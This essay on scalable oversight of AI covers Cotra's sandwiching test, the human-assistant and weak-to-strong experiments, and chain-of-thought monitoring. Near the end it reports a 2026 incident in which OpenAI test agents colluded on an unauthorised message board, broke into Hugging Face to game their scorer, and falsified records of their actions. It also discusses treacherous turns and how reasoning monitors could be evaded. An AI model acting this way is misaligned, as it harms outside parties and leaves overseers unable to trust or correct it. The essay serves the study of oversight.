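Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for this kind of practice in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Her example was health advice from GPT-3. The model was trained on far more text about illness than most people have read, so it could probably advise a patient better than strangers on Reddit. But OpenAI had trained it to continue text, so it might imitate one of those strangers instead. Cotra asked how people could get the model's best advice when its training covered more medicine than they knew, and how they could tell that they had it.

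Ajeya Cotra called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it was better than some group of people at one task, even if the model itself was quite general. She thought AlphaGo Zero taught little about supervising such models, because the result of a game already gives the program an adequate training signal. She thought the same of most work on self-driving cars, where engineers can use simple measures such as the distance to other cars. She wanted researchers to use large language models and "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving advice, for which nobody can write down a scoring rule. If she was right, experience with games and cars was poor preparation for supervising general AI, even if it was useful for running large training jobs.

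Cotra expected know-how to be one of the benefits. Developers have to decide which judges to hire, how to train them, what questions to ask, and how to combine and check their answers. She guessed that these details would affect how well human feedback worked on more capable models. She accepted that developers would learn most of them eventually, but thought learning them sooner could matter a good deal.

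### The sandwiching test

Cotra proposed an experiment called "sandwiching", in which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Suppose the task is to write short computer programs:

1. Professional programmers train a model by showing it good programs and judging its attempts. Its performance becomes the target.
2. People who can't program train another copy. They may use any help except the experts', such as a second model that explains technical terms, or they may divide the problem into parts small enough to judge.
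3. The researchers compare the two models.

If the second model is as good as the first, the non-programmers have found a way to supervise work they could not do themselves. Once models surpass every expert, nobody can set the target in the first step. Cotra saw no particular reason why a method that had worked for many tasks and levels of human skill should fail at that point.

### Objections from Yudkowsky, Hubinger and Wentworth

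Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, commented on a draft. Yudkowsky thought that a method could easily fail at that point. It might work only while the model can't predict in detail how its judges think, or only while training pushes the model fairly gently towards a high score. He wanted researchers to list such conditions instead of announcing that they had solved the problem. But he liked OpenAI's work on summaries, and said his institute might fund a similar project if nobody else would.

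The worst case is a "treacherous turn", in which a model behaves well during training because it detects that its developers are watching, then pursues other aims when it gets the chance. Practice with models too weak to plan such a turn may teach developers little about it. Cotra admitted that her projects were not designed to address treachery, but she expected weaker models to show milder forms first, while researchers still had time to study them. She also argued that much of the danger came from more ordinary failures, and that few other kinds of research tackled treachery directly.

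Hubinger feared that researchers would spend most of their time on engineering for one product, such as a medical adviser. He preferred asking them to make GPT-3 answer honestly. Cotra replied that they might then focus on errors that people can easily spot and neglect cases where the model knows more than people do. Hubinger thought this was a good point but still expected much of the know-how to develop by default.

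He was largely right about that. OpenAI published InstructGPT the next year, with detailed methods for choosing and training labellers. A reader who reviewed Cotra's essay 20 months after it appeared found many people fine-tuning models with human feedback, but few working on sandwiching. Companies had a commercial reason to learn how to get good judgements from people, but much less reason to set aside their best judges and test whether worse ones could do the job.

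The AI safety researcher John Wentworth made a more basic objection, that training on human approval can produce work that looks good to the judges without being good. He compared sandwiching to hiring a lawyer to draft a business contract. The owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law, but even after centuries of people working this way, an owner who was also a legal expert would usually get a much better contract. Cotra agreed that work that only looks good was a major problem, and that the experts must stay out of the training completely. But she thought that attempts at sandwiching could help researchers find better methods as well as show that they needed them.

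### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

These objections reflected an older disagreement about how general AI would arrive, which Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson expected AI to develop like most technologies, through many small improvements, with projects copying and adapting one another's work. He admired Cyc because he thought a mind needed a large stock of knowledge more than a clever design. Yudkowsky thought one project might find a few key insights, build a system that could improve itself, and quickly overtake the rest. Such a project would need little from its rivals, and he thought knowledge would be hard to transfer between systems with different designs.

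Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed again in 2017, after AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky saw it as a simple design overtaking years of accumulated work on Go within days. Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists.

If Hanson is right, developers will have many chances to practise, because each system will resemble earlier ones and companies can learn from each other's mistakes. Yudkowsky's view implies that the most important system may differ too much from its predecessors for that practice to help, and that developers may have no time to learn from it. The amount that developers have borrowed from each other so far favours Hanson. OpenAI, for example, built its GPT models on a design from Google. But language models picked up their knowledge from text, rather than having people enter it carefully by hand, as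 Hanson admired in Cyc, and the leading companies now publish less about their methods.

Yudkowsky's scenario also depends on AI that improves itself, which developers are only now approaching. Pachocki expects systems to drive more and more of their own development over the next few years. If he is right, the past would be a weaker guide to how much warning developers will get.

### People with an unreliable assistant

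At Anthropic, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version of Cotra's test. They asked people multiple-choice questions that were too hard for them, and let them chat with a language model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, and needed specialist knowledge. Others, from a test called QuALITY, were about a story of some 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to read. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

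| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57 | 49 |
| The model alone, best method | 66 | 67 |
| One person with the model | 75 | 77 |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78 | 86 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90 | 94 |

A person working with the model did better than either alone, though still well below the experts. Voting also helped, particularly with questions about the stories, because these had right answers, unlike judgements of summaries.

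Participants also picked up the kind of know-how Cotra had in mind. They learned to ask for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, and to request a quotation they could check against the story. Some reset the conversation and asked the model about each possible answer in a separate true-or-false question, to see whether it contradicted itself. A business owner can't do this with a lawyer, who would remember the earlier conversation, so Wentworth's comparison may be a little too pessimistic.

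Part of this know-how soon became outdated. Participants learned to distrust the model's arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, but that no longer makes sense as general advice now that models prove major theorems. Asking the model for a quotation is still sensible. The test was also soon out of date, because four months later GPT-4 alone scored higher on MMLU than the four people and their assistant had.

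The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people on each test. Bowman and colleagues left out one person from each group who, without help, did far better than the others, because sandwiching needs participants who lack the relevant skill. They also showed people the right answer after each question, which made it easier to learn which tactics worked but isn't possible when supervising a model on questions that no one has solved.

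The results also partly support Wentworth's worry about appearances. On MMLU, access to the model raised people's average confidence from 54 to 80 per cent. When an answer had the maximum confidence of 99 per cent in the weighted vote, it was right only 81 per cent of the time. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

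Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human supervisors with a small language model. This let OpenAI run many more tests, and control how much weaker the supervisor was than the model it supervised. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This is the supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor answer new questions, with some mistakes, and fine-tune a large model on its answers. This is the student.
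3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. Its score is the ceiling.

The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60 per cent of questions right, the student 75 and the ceiling model 90. The student has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.5. If the student had only copied the supervisor, mistakes included, the PGR would be 0.

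A student can beat its supervisor because it has already learned a lot about the task in pretraining. The supervisor's answers may be enough to show it what people want, even though many are wrong. On 22 language tests, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. When the smallest supervisor taught the largest student, the median recovery was only about 25 per cent. Rewarding the student during training for keeping its confident answers when it disagreed with the supervisor raised that figure to nearly 80 per cent.

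The method worked less well on chess puzzles. Students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40 per cent when the supervisor was only slightly weaker. Training a series of models, each supervising the next larger one, improved the results.

The team also used the method to train reward models for ChatGPT. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent. Using a series of models, which had helped with chess, made no difference. This is the least encouraging result, because developers use reward models to train assistants. If they had relied on the standard language tests, they would have been too optimistic about the method.

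In that task, when the supervisor was much weaker, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers could have stopped training at the best moment, but only by using the correct answers to identify it, which Burns and colleagues call "cheating". Anyone supervising a model on work that people can't check would face the same problem.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives two reasons why its test may be easier than the real problem. First, human writing already contains much of the skill that the student models needed, whereas knowledge beyond any person's might be harder to draw out. Second, a small model's mistakes may be hard to imitate, whereas future models will have read a great deal about how people think, so they might learn to give the answer that a human judge expects instead of the true one.

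A later paper, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), partly explains the gain by linking it to how much the student's answers differ from the supervisor's. This fits the earlier finding that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. But disagreement helps only when the student is right, and a person who can't check the answers may not be able to tell whether it is. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) starts from the same three steps and the same measure, so it too relies on correct answers to show how well the supervision worked.

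### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, and some of them broke into Hugging Face. Cotra, now at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated on OpenAI's premises with a METR colleague and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 went on to join the attack.

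Their main motive was to get a passing mark. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and they began looking for ways to fool the program that scored the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face more to learn how this program worked than to steal the answers.

This resembles the 2017 simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Developers had known for years that training can reward the appearance of success. Experience with simple systems had prepared them to recognise the problem but had not taught them how to prevent it in agents that could write software and work together. Wentworth's objection concerned human judges, but it also applies to an automatic scorer.

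Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help their "peers" find a way to cheat. More than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board during the attack took part.

As Pachocki notes, the agents followed the rule against manipulating people, so some of their training seems to have worked. But they may have followed it partly because they had other ways to reach their goals. We can't tell from one incident how reliably they would follow it if deception were the easiest way.

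Another method is to pretrain the model on texts chosen to encourage good behaviour. Pachocki says this can also fail if developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult goals. The model may keep producing well-meaning thoughts but distort them to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model.

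Cotra predicted in 2021 that milder forms of treachery would appear before the worst ones. The July incident partly fits this prediction, since agents behaved badly on a large scale without causing a catastrophe, and outsiders could study it. But it fell well short of a treacherous turn, because in the cases the investigators saw, agents that planned to falsify records of their actions were trying to fool the scoring program, not people.

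Developers can learn from such a warning, but it may not lead them to a solution in time. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July test, thanks to research OpenAI had long been doing. He also warns that alignment may not keep up with models' growing intelligence.

### Reading a model's reasoning

The investigators could study the agents' motives by reading their chains of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading a model's chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions. The July incident supports this. Agents looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. But the agents did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though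 the scorer might have been able to read that too.

Developers could not have practised monitoring a model's written reasoning on AlphaGo, which wrote no explanation of its moves. Pachocki says that progress on reasoning models made the method possible, and that OpenAI saw its value while developing them. The company tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning, because a model that learned to write acceptable-looking thoughts might hide its real plans. This concern was the main reason it hid o1's full reasoning from users, who might otherwise have pressed the company to tidy it up.

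Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called the method a "new and fragile opportunity". Hubinger and Pachocki were among the authors. A year later, Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on it less and less, for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. This makes it harder to leave the reasoning alone.
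- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining lets them solve harder problems without writing any reasoning down.

A model's design may weaken the method further. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model repeat internal calculations without writing out each step. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called OpenAI's use of it "potentially reckless". He said that reading the agents' reasoning had been one of the few ways to work out what happened in July.

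Practice with one generation of models can therefore lose its value with the next, even when both are general. Pachocki hopes to improve the monitoring of written reasoning and combine it with systems that examine a network's internal activity. For now, he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.
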